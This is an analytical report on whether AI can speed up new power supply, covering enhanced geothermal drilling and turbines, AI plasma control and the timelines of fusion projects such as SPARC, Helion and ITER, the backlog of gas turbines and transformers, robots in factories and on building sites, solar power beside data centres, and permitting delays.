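The United States has plenty of hot rock. In 2025 the US Geological Survey estimated that enhanced geothermal plants could supply 135 gigawatts in the Great Basin, which covers most of Nevada and parts of neighbouring states. That is about a tenth of the country's current generating capacity. Fervo estimates that Cape Station alone could support 4.3 gigawatts. GeoExpro's *Cape Station and the case of the missing reserves report* objects that the independent study behind the company's estimates measured the heat in the ground, not how much of it the wells could extract.

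Adding 5 gigawatts a year would take 100 of Fervo's 50-megawatt blocks, or 800 to 1,000 wells under Fervo's plan. If a rig needs a month per well, including the move to the next one, the industry would need about 70 to 80 rigs. American oil and gas companies were using roughly 550 at the end of 2025. If each well supplied only 2 megawatts, as in GeoExpro's estimate for the Cape Station test, the industry would need more than 200 rigs. Geothermal companies would also have to outbid oil companies for rigs and fracturing crews, which is harder when oil is expensive, as it has been since the war with Iran began.

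Turbines could be a tighter limit. Fervo has firm contracts for 500 megawatts of turbines and a broader agreement with the manufacturer Turboden for another 1.7 gigawatts. That larger agreement would cover only four months of construction at 5 gigawatts a year. Geothermal developers worldwide have recently added only about 0.4 gigawatts a year. Geothermal turbines come from different production lines than gas turbines, so they avoid the current gas turbine backlog, but manufacturers would have to expand enormously. Better fracture design could reduce the number of wells needed, but the same capacity would still require as many turbines.

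Cost forecasts depend on much the same expansion. The Department of Energy's target is $45 per megawatt-hour by 2035, which would require capital costs close to Fervo's $3,000 goal. In August 2026, Fervo Energy set a target of 1.1 gigawatts by 2030 (*Form 8-K*, 2026), which is less than 0.1% of present American capacity. Fervo would have to grow by about 80% a year to go from 0.1 gigawatts at the start of 2027 to 1.1 gigawatts at the end of 2030. If the industry started from Fervo's 2030 total and kept growing at that rate, it would add about 3 gigawatts in 2033 and more than 5 in 2034. By then, Cape Station's first wells will have been running for seven or eight years, long enough to show whether they cool early.

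## Can AI bring fusion power forward?

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It would supply firm power from plentiful fuel, and was one of the technologies Altman hoped would follow natural gas. No fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it used. AI is already good at controlling and simulating the hot gas inside these machines. But many of the remaining problems involve materials, fuel and repairs, and engineers can't fully solve those until somebody builds a plant.

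### What a fusion plant has to do

Most projects plan to fuse deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius before enough of them collide hard enough to fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. A tokamak, the most common type of fusion machine, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma away from the walls of a doughnut-shaped chamber.

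Each fusion produces a helium nucleus, which carries 20% of the energy, and a neutron, which carries 80%. The magnetic field traps the helium, which helps keep the plasma hot. The neutron flies straight through the field and heats the surrounding wall, and a power plant would use that heat to make steam.

Physicists measure success by the plasma gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. A Q above 1 is often called "net energy", but it is a long way from net electricity:

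net electricity = turbine efficiency × (fusion power + heating power) − heating power ÷ heater efficiency − power for magnets, pumps and cooling

Suppose the heaters put 50 megawatts into the plasma, the heaters and turbines are each 40% efficient, and everything else on the site uses 50 megawatts:

| Q | Fusion power (MW) | Electricity output (MW) | Electricity use (MW) | Net electricity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
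| 1 | 50 | 40 | 175 | −135 |
| 10 | 500 | 220 | 175 | 45 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 520 | 175 | 345 |

This plant would need a Q of about 8 just to power itself. According to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), only the National Ignition Facility in California has so far passed a Q of 1. The facility, which fires lasers at tiny fuel capsules, first did so in 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

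A commercial plant also has to make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, and its inner wall has to survive years of neutron bombardment.

### AI at the controls

A plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds, so a control system must adjust the magnets thousands of times a second. The Swiss tokamak TCV has 19 magnetic coils, and engineers used to write a separate controller for each. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022) describes a single neural network that runs all 19 directly from the sensor readings. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. It then held real plasmas in several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once, which nobody had done in TCV before.

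Training in a simulator was important because TCV runs for up to three seconds and then needs 15 minutes to cool down. That allows about 12 seconds of plasma an hour, which several research groups have to share.

In 2024, Seo, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to avoid a more dangerous problem called a tearing instability. In this instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and can end the plasma abruptly. Their model learned from past DIII-D experiments to predict tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and a controller adjusted the heating and the plasma's shape to keep the risk low. They tested the system on only a few plasmas.

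Most early AI controllers were one-off demonstrations like these. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a common system that can run several AI models side by side and is meant to update its commands every 5 to 50 milliseconds. Researchers have used it in five kinds of experiment, including tearing control and the prediction of heat bursts at the plasma's edge. If a sensor fails, the models that need it don't run. By August 2026, a team had also demonstrated neural-network control of the plasma's shape on Britain's MAST Upgrade (*Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, 2026).

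Engineers still have to plan each type of plasma and tune a controller for it. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a single controller to handle many plans and tested it on 1,024 plans in simulation. The controller had to form a divertor configuration, a magnetic shape that steers exhaust heat to an armoured part of the wall. It formed this shape in 86% of cases, held it for more than half a second in 67%, and still had it at the end in 58%. In most failures, the plan required electric currents so dense that it may have been impossible. The result is useful for planning experiments, but a power plant would need far better reliability, because one sudden loss of control can damage the wall.

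### Faster simulation and design

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three projects with CFS. A fast simulator, TORAX, calculates how heat, current and particles move through the plasma. AI then searches for the settings that should produce the most fusion power within the machine's limits. The partners are also training controllers to sweep the exhaust heat along the wall so that no spot gets too hot.

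CFS plans to run millions of virtual experiments before it switches SPARC on. A CFS manager says TORAX has saved "countless hours" of setup work, but neither CFS nor Google has published a measured gain. The controllers also haven't been tested on SPARC, which has yet to produce plasma. Google has invested in CFS and agreed to buy 200 megawatts from its first power plant. Commercial Fusion, a trade publication, notes that the partnership covers modelling and operation, not SPARC's core design.

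AI could therefore help most after SPARC starts. Suppose the team would normally need 1,000 plasma pulses to reach its target, at ten a day. If AI halved that number, it would save 50 operating days, which is short compared with the about six years CFS will have spent building the machine.

AI can help more with design in stellarators, which use twisted coils to shape the magnetic field and don't need a strong current in the plasma. Stellarators largely avoid the sudden failures that make tokamaks hard to control, but engineers must search an enormous number of possible coil shapes. In 2025, Burby, Maldonado and colleagues developed a data-driven method to predict whether fast particles will escape from a given field. The University of Texas says the method makes this part of the design about ten times faster.

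A good stellarator design can still be very hard to build. In 2008 the United States cancelled a half-built stellarator at Princeton after long delays and cost overruns, partly because its twisted parts had to fit together so precisely. AI would help more if it found shapes that still worked when the coils were a few millimetres out of place.

### Promised dates

| Machine | Earlier promise | Plan in late 2026 |
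|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Net fusion energy by 2025 (promised in 2021) | First plasma in 2027 |
| Polaris (Helion) | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Some electricity from fusion |
| Orion (Helion) | Electricity by 2028, rising to 50 megawatts | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power by the end of 2030 |
| ITER | First plasma in 2025, tritium experiments in 2035 (2016 schedule) | Research operation in 2034, tritium experiments in 2039 |

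SPARC's recent delays have been small. In October 2025, CFS expected to turn it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). By January, Fortune (2026) reported that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of 2026 and produce its first plasma in 2027. Fusion Energy Base later reported that it was about 80% built, with construction due to finish in early to mid-2027.

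CFS predicts that SPARC will produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power at a Q above 10, and plans to follow it in the early 2030s with ARC, a 400-megawatt power plant in Virginia (both figures are from World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). In 2021, CFS expected to reach net energy in four years, but it will take at least six. If ARC overruns by the same proportion, a plant promised for mid-2032 will arrive in about 2035.

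Helion, which Altman has backed, has a very different design, in which magnets squeeze the plasma until it fuses. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current in the coils. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) explains that this would generate electricity without steam. Helion's contract with Microsoft requires its Orion plant to be on the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether that means supplying electricity.

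Two physicists have more basic doubts about Helion's design. Timothée Nicolas calculates that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner doubts that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy before the nuclei cool, and much more efficiently than older estimates suggest. It could settle much of the argument by publishing how much electricity enters and leaves Polaris in each pulse, but it shares less about its research than its competitors do.

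ITER, an international tokamak in southern France, is much larger than SPARC. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that crews installed the seventh of ITER's nine main modules in late November 2026 and that the last two should follow by mid-2027. ITER aims for a Q of 10 but will not generate electricity.

### What only a built machine can show

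In a "burning" plasma, helium from the fusion reactions supplies more than half the heat. Because helium carries a fifth of the fusion energy:

helium's share of the heating = Q ÷ (Q + 5)

Helium supplies 67% of the plasma's heat at a Q of 10. It supplied about 12% in the best tokamak result so far, a Q of 0.67 at the JET machine in Britain in 1997. Operators can't directly turn down the helium's heating the way they can turn down a heater. AI models trained on existing tokamaks have no data from a plasma that mostly heats itself, so they will first be tested on one at SPARC or ITER.

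SPARC will reveal much less about neutron damage, because it will run for only about ten seconds at a time. Even 10,000 such pulses would add up to about 28 hours, while a power plant has to run for thousands of hours a year. Fusion neutrons knock atoms in the steel out of position and create helium bubbles that can make it brittle. Neutrons in fission reactors mostly have less energy and produce far less helium in steel, so decades of fission data are only a partial guide. Spain is building a facility called IFMIF-DONES to expose small samples to neutrons more like those from fusion, but it won't start until the 2030s. AI can help choose the alloys to test there, but they will still need years of exposure.

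Tritium is also scarce. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, roughly twice the world's civilian stock. It would have to make more by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else. Designers therefore add materials such as beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one hits them.

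Nobody has yet run a complete tritium breeding system on a fusion plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will test its method at a new British facility, according to its *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. The result will affect how fast fusion can spread. A one-gigawatt plant that makes 5% more tritium than it burns gains about 2.8 kilograms a year, ignoring radioactive decay. If a new plant needs 5 kilograms to start, each existing plant can supply one about every two years. With a 1% surplus, it would take nine years.

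Maintenance will be hard because neutrons make the inside of the machine too radioactive for people to enter, so robots will have to replace the wall. If a wall lasts two years and takes six months to replace, the plant runs 80% of the time. If it lasts only one year, that falls to 67%. Access is awkward in SPARC even before anything is radioactive. Crews have to thread each half of its chamber through nine magnets before welding the halves together, and OODA Loop reports that some assembly steps are irreversible.

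### If design took no time

Suppose AI could produce a complete, well-checked design instantly. A company would still have to build a pilot plant, run it until parts wear out, examine them and build an improved version. These durations are rough guesses, but the fast case assumes that crews build a power plant in less time than CFS is taking to build SPARC:

| Step | Fast case (years) | Slow case (years) |
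|---|---|---|
| Build the pilot plant | 4 | 7 |
| Start it up and reach full power | 1 | 2 |
| Run it until the inner wall wears out | 2 | 4 |
| Remove, examine and replace worn parts | 1 | 2 |
| Build an improved plant | 3 | 5 |
| Start it up and reach full power | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 21 |

If construction of the pilot plant started in 2028, the improved plant would reach full power between 2040 and 2049. A company could start building the improved plant as soon as the pilot reached full power. That would move the earliest date from 2040 to 2037, but both plants would have any flaw that took years to appear.

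A second redesign would add another seven years in the fast case. If AI's predictions were good enough to make that redesign unnecessary, saving those seven years would probably be AI's biggest contribution to fusion. Even then, ten plants the size of ARC would add only 4 gigawatts, about 0.3% of current American generating capacity.

### A lighter licence

Regulators are unlikely to cause much of this delay. A fusion plant has no chain reaction to run out of control, and its chamber holds only a tiny amount of fuel at any moment. The main hazards are tritium leaks and radioactive parts. In 2023 the NRC therefore decided to regulate fusion under its rules for "byproduct material", which also cover radioactive materials in hospitals. Many states can issue these licences themselves.

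Tennessee's fusion rules took effect in early June 2026. By the end of August the state had given Type One Energy its first licence for a commercial fusion machine, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026). The company can now start the first phase of its project, a prototype stellarator on the site of a former coal plant. It hopes to follow this with a 400-megawatt power plant in full operation by 2034. Washington State has also given Helion licences for radioactive materials and air emissions at Orion, according to Łysoń's *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (2026).

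Type One therefore has its licence about eight years before it expects the larger plant to reach full power. If Tennessee's review had taken 15 months longer, as long as the NRC's review of Natrium, the schedule would have grown by about 16% at most. AI that drafted the application instantly would save less than that.

### Would fusion power be cheap?

Deuterium comes from water, and a plant would use only a few hundred kilograms of lithium a year, so fuel would add very little to the price of electricity. Almost all of the cost would come from building and repairing the machine. CFS puts ARC in the billion-dollar range, not the tens of billions, according to Fusion Energy Base. That leaves room for very different electricity prices. If investors recover the money over 30 years at 8% interest, as in the geothermal example, a 400-megawatt plant would need to earn:

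| Construction cost | Cost per kilowatt | Running 90% of the time | Running 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2,500 | $28 per MWh | $42 per MWh |
| $3 billion | $7,500 | $85 per MWh | $127 per MWh |
| $6 billion | $15,000 | $169 per MWh | $254 per MWh |

These figures leave out staff, replacement walls and interest during construction. At $3 billion, ARC could compete at the $100 to $130 per megawatt-hour that Rystad gives for clean firm power if it ran reliably, but probably not if robots spent much of the year replacing its wall. No company has run a fusion power plant, so nobody knows which row or column is realistic.

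Some parts could become much cheaper with repetition. SPARC needs 18 large D-shaped magnets, which CFS makes in its own factory, and Shankland quotes an engineer who found the first 13 practically identical in tests. If each later plant also used 18, ten more plants would bring the total from 18 to 198, or about three and a half doublings. At a 20% learning rate, the cost of a magnet would fall by more than half. But there would be fewer chances to improve the chamber and the robots, and the steam turbines are already mature.

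A plant that makes steam also has a minimum cost, however cheap its fusion machine becomes. If the turbines, cooling system and buildings cost $1,500 per kilowatt, they alone add about $17 per megawatt-hour. Helion's method would avoid much of that cost, so it could make fusion considerably cheaper if the company is right about the physics. Because fuel costs so little, owners of any fusion plant would run it as much as they could at almost any electricity price, so a price rise would bring more fusion power only once somebody had built another plant.

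## Can automated factories and building sites add capacity faster?

The shortage of gas turbines that held up American power plants in early 2025 continues. A power company that ordered a large turbine in late 2026 might not receive it until 2030 or later. Robots might shorten the wait if they let factories and building crews produce more with the same floor space and workers.

### The queue for gas turbines

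GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026) reported that its gas turbine contracts rose from 62 to 83 gigawatts in the last three months of 2025. By July, the company had 116 gigawatts under contract, with some deliveries as late as 2031 (GE Vernova, 2026). The total reached 122 gigawatts in October, when customers were already buying slots for 2032 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*).

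At the company's new production rate of 20 gigawatts a year, that is six years of work, though some of it may never turn into power plants. Only 53 of the 116 gigawatts in July were firm orders, and the other 63 were reservations for places on the production line. Customers have often paid 20 to 25% of the price in advance for a place, GE Vernova (2026) told investors, but they may not yet have a fuel supply or a builder. New orders and reservations also fell, from 20 gigawatts in the second quarter to 11 in the third. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* that the company's chief executive, Scott Strazik, acknowledged the slowdown. Data centres make up only about a fifth of its gas customers, and most of the others are utilities.

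Siemens Energy has a shorter queue, of about three years. It shipped 6 gigawatts of gas turbines between April and June and had a backlog of 69 gigawatts (Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). In November its executives told analysts that demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

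GE Vernova expects its 2026 turbine orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. It plans to raise production from 20 gigawatts a year to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. If the price rise were the only cause of the expansion, the supply elasticity would be about 0.4 over two years and 1 over four. These estimates are crude because the company had planned part of the expansion before the latest price rise, and the mix of turbines differs between the 2025 and 2026 orders. Still, they are similar to estimates for shale oil, which is surprising for a factory product.

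High prices have also attracted a smaller competitor. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian manufacturer, is returning to the American market, according to Patel's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). Its return gives buyers another supplier, but it will add less to world supply if Ansaldo has to compete with the three big makers for the same parts.

### Why the makers are cautious

Turbine makers have built too many factories before. American power companies ordered huge numbers of gas turbines around 2000, but orders collapsed within a few years. Manufacturers had too much capacity again in the 2010s. In 2017, Siemens estimated that they could make about 400 large turbines a year worldwide, while customers wanted about 110. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, mostly in its power businesses, and General Electric announced 12,000. A year later, General Electric wrote off about $22 billion,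 mostly from its power business.

Suppose a turbine maker can spend $1 billion on an expansion that then earns $250 million a year for up to ten years, and it wants a 10% return. The table shows its gain or loss in today's money:

| Time to build the expansion | Demand lasts | Demand collapses seven years after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | Gains $154 million | Loses $405 million |
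| One year | Gains $396 million | Loses $10 million |

A three-year expansion is a bad bet if the company puts the chance of a collapse above about 28%. AI can't predict whether the boom will last, and is itself a large part of the uncertainty. But if automation cut the building time to one year, the company would collect two more years of profit before a collapse and almost break even despite it. Faster building makes companies more willing to build at all, which may matter more than the two years it saves.

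The companies do have money to expand. GE Vernova returned about $4 billion to shareholders in the first half of 2026 and spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment combined. In October it doubled its share buyback programme to $20 billion (Phillips's *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (2026)). Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion in extra buybacks in November (Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026)).

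GE Vernova is expanding inside its existing buildings and paying for it with customers' deposits, so the customers carry much of the risk. Strazik told investors in July that he considered supply and demand for large turbines well balanced for the next five or six years. That balance suits a manufacturer with a full order book and rising prices, but buyers who want power in 2028 would probably disagree with him.

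### What a turbine or transformer factory needs

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades just behind the flame. The gas that hits them can be hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy, so they need narrow cooling channels inside. Many of these blades are single crystals, which resist stretching better. Foundries cast them by drawing the mould slowly out of a furnace. Few foundries can do this, and they also supply the makers of jet engines.

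Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are also in short supply. Buyers of large ones faced waits of about two and a half years in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Transformer cores are made of thin sheets of a special steel whose crystals all point the same way, and only one company produces it in the United States. Workers wind the copper coils of large transformers mostly by hand, partly because each utility orders its own design.

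| What the factory needs | Why more of it takes time | What automation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Blade castings | Few foundries, slow furnaces, long tests before a turbine maker accepts a new supplier | Inspect blades, adjust furnaces, reduce scrap |
| Large forgings for the rotor | Very large presses that few companies own | Schedule the presses better |
| Transformer steel | Few mills, and a new production line takes years | Improve the yield of existing lines |
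| Machine tools | Other manufacturers want them too | Keep them running overnight |
| Skilled workers | Months or years of training | Take over machining, inspection and some assembly |

Automation could clearly help with the last two rows. GE Vernova expected to have installed about 400 new machines in its gas turbine factories by the end of 2026, and in July it bought Robotech Automation, a small firm of robotics engineers. GE Vernova had started hiring and training workers a year before it needed them. Robots that could copy a skilled machinist's work would remove the need for that head start.

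GE Vernova's switchgear production gives some evidence of how much a factory can increase output without new buildings. Switchgear is the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits. The company made about 9,000 units of one type in 2025 and planned to make about 10,500 in 2026. It attributes the planned 17% increase to extra shifts, less waste and more automation, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

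Castings and steel are harder to speed up, because software can't make metal cool faster without spoiling it, but it can reduce waste. If a foundry scraps 30% of its blades and better furnace control halves that share, it gets 21% more good blades from the same furnaces. These numbers are illustrative, since foundries rarely publish their scrap rates. Any larger increase needs new furnaces. GE Vernova is counting on more castings and forgings in 2027 to reach its 2028 target.

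Transformer makers are expanding at a similar pace. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030. GE Vernova's factories abroad will help fill the $800 million of American transformer orders it took in the first half of 2026. Utilities could speed this up without any new technology by agreeing on a few standard designs, because robots wind identical coils much more easily than different ones.

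### Solar and battery factories

Making solar panels doesn't depend on scarce foundries, and machines already do most of the work. First Solar's newest large factory, in Louisiana, can produce 3.5 gigawatts of panels a year with a little over 700 workers. The company turns a sheet of glass into a finished panel in about four hours, and it reduced the number of workers per panel long before the current AI boom. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, factory labour adds about 2 cents per watt to a panel that sells for around 30 cents per watt in the United States. Removing every worker would lower the price by only about 7%.

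Companies also build these factories fast. First Solar announced the $1.1 billion Louisiana plant in the summer of 2023 and started production two years later. Tesla broke ground on a factory for grid batteries in Shanghai in May 2024 and was producing them less than nine months later. The factory's planned annual output of 40 gigawatt-hours of batteries is enough to supply 10 gigawatts for four hours. Tesla assembles the batteries there from cells that other companies make, so building a complete supply chain would take longer.

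By the end of 2024 the world's solar panel factories could make over 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, while developers installed about 600. The supply of panels is therefore very elastic in the short run for any country that accepts Chinese ones. The United States restricts them. By early 2025 its own factories could assemble more than 50 gigawatts of panels a year but make only a few gigawatts of the silicon cells that go into most of them.

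Installing solar panels takes more labour than making them. AES, an American power company, has developed a robot called Maximo that lifts panels into place for workers to fasten. AES reports that the robot placed more than one panel a minute at the company's Bellefield project in California, and that crews using it installed up to 24 panels per worker per hour, nearly twice the usual rate. The two figures fit a crew of two or three. Both figures come from the robot's developer and describe good days, so the average gain is probably smaller.

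Even so, robotic installation could scale up easily. A robot that mounts one 600-watt panel a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, installs 72 megawatts a year. Fewer than 600 robots could mount the 40 gigawatts that American developers planned to complete in a year. The cost savings would be modest, because crews also have to drive steel posts, dig trenches and connect cables. If site labour makes up 10% of a solar farm's cost and mounting panels is a third of that work, doubling the speed of mounting cuts the farm's total cost by less than 2%. Robots would help more where workers are scarce or summers are too hot for people to lift panels all day.

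### Handmer's case for solar beside the data centre

Casey Handmer, a physicist who used to work at NASA, thinks solar panels and batteries will power most AI, and that AI companies will install them beside data centres instead of connecting to the grid. He argued this in Patel's *China is killing the US on energy*, a 2025 podcast interview. Handmer runs Terraform Industries, which is developing a way to make fuel from solar power, so he would benefit from cheap panels.

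Like CSIS, Handmer thinks AI companies care much more about getting power quickly than about its price, because users get far more value from an AI model than they pay for it. At first that led companies to truck-mounted gas turbines, but a buildout of 50 or 100 gigawatts a year would exhaust the supply of turbines. Solar panels come from dozens of competing manufacturers who can expand much faster. A data centre with its own panels and batteries also needs no outside power line, only an optical fibre.

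Patel objected that a surge in demand should make turbines cheaper too. Handmer replied that a bank financing a turbine factory would wait three to five years for the first benefits and then depend on about 20 years of sales, in competition with solar panels that keep getting cheaper. He puts the solar learning rate at 43%, about twice the usual long-run estimate, but his argument also works with the lower figure. GE Vernova has since used customers' deposits instead of bank loans to fund its expansion. That expansion still stops at 30 gigawatts a year in 2030, which suggests that Handmer was right about the caution over expanding but partly wrong about its cause.

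To estimate the cost of his proposal, suppose a data centre uses a steady gigawatt. In Texas, panels produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so 4 gigawatts of panels would generate enough electricity over a year, and 6 gigawatts would leave a margin for winter and battery losses. The system would also include batteries that can run the data centre for 24 hours. If panels cost $1 per watt installed and batteries $125 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries and 6 gigawatts of panels cost $9 billion in total. At 8% interest, with panels that last 30 years and batteries that last 15, this comes to about $100 per megawatt-hour.

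Engineers from Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids reached a similar figure in *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (2024). They estimated $109 per megawatt-hour for a system that gets 90% of its energy from solar and the rest from gas, compared with $86 for gas turbines alone. For a one-gigawatt data centre, the difference is about $200 million a year. If the data centre costs $40 billion and its equipment lasts five years, solar would raise its yearly cost by only 2 to 3%.

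Cost is therefore a weak objection, but reliability is a stronger one. Handmer wants power 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of failure a year, and a 24-hour battery can't cover a week of heavy cloud. He would build more panels and sell the surplus to nearby towns on ordinary days. Backup generators are another option, but a system that gets only 10% of its energy from gas may still need a full gigawatt of them for the worst days. These could be simple engines instead of large turbines, which are scarce. The operator could also slow the chips down when power is short. Losing the equivalent of five days of computing a year would waste about $110 million of the $8 billion annual equipment cost, roughly what another gigawatt of panels would cost per year.

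Land is the other difficulty. At 6 acres per megawatt, 6 gigawatts of panels would cover 36,000 acres, about two and a half times the area of Manhattan. Handmer calls the idea that there is too little land "garbage" and suggests west Texas and Nevada, where the land doesn't have to be in one piece. He concedes that assembling the land and getting permits is "kind of a nightmare". Patel also points out that many of Handmer's timelines describe what a country could do with wartime urgency rather than forecast what will happen.

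Handmer forecast that most data centres that break ground in 2027 will get most of their power from solar. So far, the evidence suggests otherwise. If data centres' share of GE Vernova's gas contracts matches their share of its customers, they have reserved about 24 gigawatts, much of it for delivery around 2030. They may cancel some of those reservations if solar and batteries prove faster, losing only their deposits.

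### Why building sites have not become more productive

Strazik told investors that after a large turbine leaves the factory, it could need another 18 months on site before it produces power, so turbines shipped in 2030 and 2031 will start up in 2032 and 2033. A smaller turbine based on a jet engine might need only six months, which is why some customers buy those to use while they wait. Construction companies are now so busy that finding one adds to the wait.

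Robots have a lot of room to improve construction, because people have had so little success making it more productive. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, found in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023) that output per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, a fall of 1% a year. Output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled over the same period.

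Bad statistics could explain some of this. If economists overestimate how fast building prices have risen, they underestimate how much builders produce. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted houses and floor area per worker, which don't depend on prices, and found that these were flat or falling too. New houses are safer and better insulated than old ones, so the true decline is probably smaller than 40%, but it is hard to find any sign of real growth.

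They also rejected the idea that builders had stopped investing in equipment. But builders did become worse at turning materials into finished buildings. In most industries, more productive companies and places take business from less productive ones. Builders can't easily ship houses between states, though, and states with more productive builders didn't gain a larger share of American construction.

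Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues proposed in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (2024) that local land-use rules are a further cause. The rules keep projects small, so builders stay small and have little reason to invest in new methods. Larger homebuilders complete several times as many houses per worker as the smallest ones.

Most of this evidence is about houses, but the record of American nuclear construction is at least as bad, even though large engineering firms build the plants. Robots on those sites would have to wait for materials and other crews, just as the workers did. A robot that works twice as fast as a person but stands idle for three-quarters of its shift adds little. A solar farm suits robots better because the site is large and flat, the work is repetitive, and a company can reuse its methods on the next farm.

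### What robots can do in late 2026

General-purpose robots have started to do useful work in factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of AI models for controlling robots, describes a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. It succeeded 96% of the time, but this was a proof of concept in a tidy building with known parts.

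General-purpose language models can control robots too, but less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis had several models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a model built mainly for text and software, but a construction company could not use a robot that fails that often.

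Even 96% is too low for long jobs. A robot with a 96% chance of getting each step right will complete a 20-step job without an error only 44% of the time. If it notices its mistakes and can try each step a second time, its chance of completing the job rises to 97%. It therefore matters how easily a mistake can be undone. A robot can pick up a car part it dropped, but a crew may have to cut out a bad weld or break up badly poured concrete. Neither test included the mud, wind, changing layouts and people walking past that robots would face on building sites.

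These abilities are improving fast enough that the 2026 figures will soon be out of date. Factories will probably benefit first, since engineers can arrange the work to suit the robot. On building sites, machines made for one repeated job, like Maximo, are years ahead of humanoids. A humanoid that could replace an electrician or a pipefitter would speed up construction of every kind of power plant, including those whose turbines are due in the early 2030s, but foundries would also need more furnaces to increase their output.

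## Can AI shorten permitting and grid connection?

Before building a power plant, a developer usually needs approval from local or state officials and an agreement to connect to the grid. Projects that use federal land, money or permits also need an environmental review, and some plants depend on another company getting permission to build a transmission line. AI can help with all of this paperwork, but developers spend much of the time waiting while other people make decisions, argue or build.

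| Approval | Typical time | Work AI can do | Time AI can't remove alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal environmental review | 2–3.5 years for the fullest kind, about a year for simpler ones | Collect site data, draft chapters, sort public comments | Seasonal wildlife surveys, comment periods, lawsuits |
| State and local siting | Months to several years | Compare sites, model noise and views | Hearings, deals with landowners, refusals |
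| Permits for a long transmission line | Often 10 years or more | Compare routes, prepare each state's application | Disputes among states, agencies and landowners |
| Grid connection | Over 3 years to an agreement, over 5 to operation | Check applications, simulate power flows, draft agreements | Withdrawals by other developers, construction of upgrades |

Developers pursue several approvals at once, so these times overlap.

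### Environmental review

Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The most thorough study, an environmental impact statement, took a median of three and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, and by 2024 the median was between two and two and a half years. Most solar and wind farms are on private land and don't need an impact statement, but many western transmission lines do.

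There is little measured evidence of how much time AI saves. In early 2026, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI tested AI agents on drafting sections of these statements. They estimated savings of one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. If drafting takes one year of a two-and-a-half-year review, a 15% saving would shorten the review by less than two months. Newer models should save more drafting time, but they would not remove the wait for seasonal fieldwork, such as counting nesting birds in spring.

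Agencies can already move fast when they want to. In May 2025 the Interior Department reviewed a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days under emergency procedures. It helped that the mine had operated before. The emergency procedures exclude wind and solar. Two months later, the department began requiring senior officials to approve even routine steps for wind and solar projects. In August it stopped work on Revolution Wind, a 715-megawatt offshore wind farm that already had its permits and was about 80% built. A court let work resume a month later.

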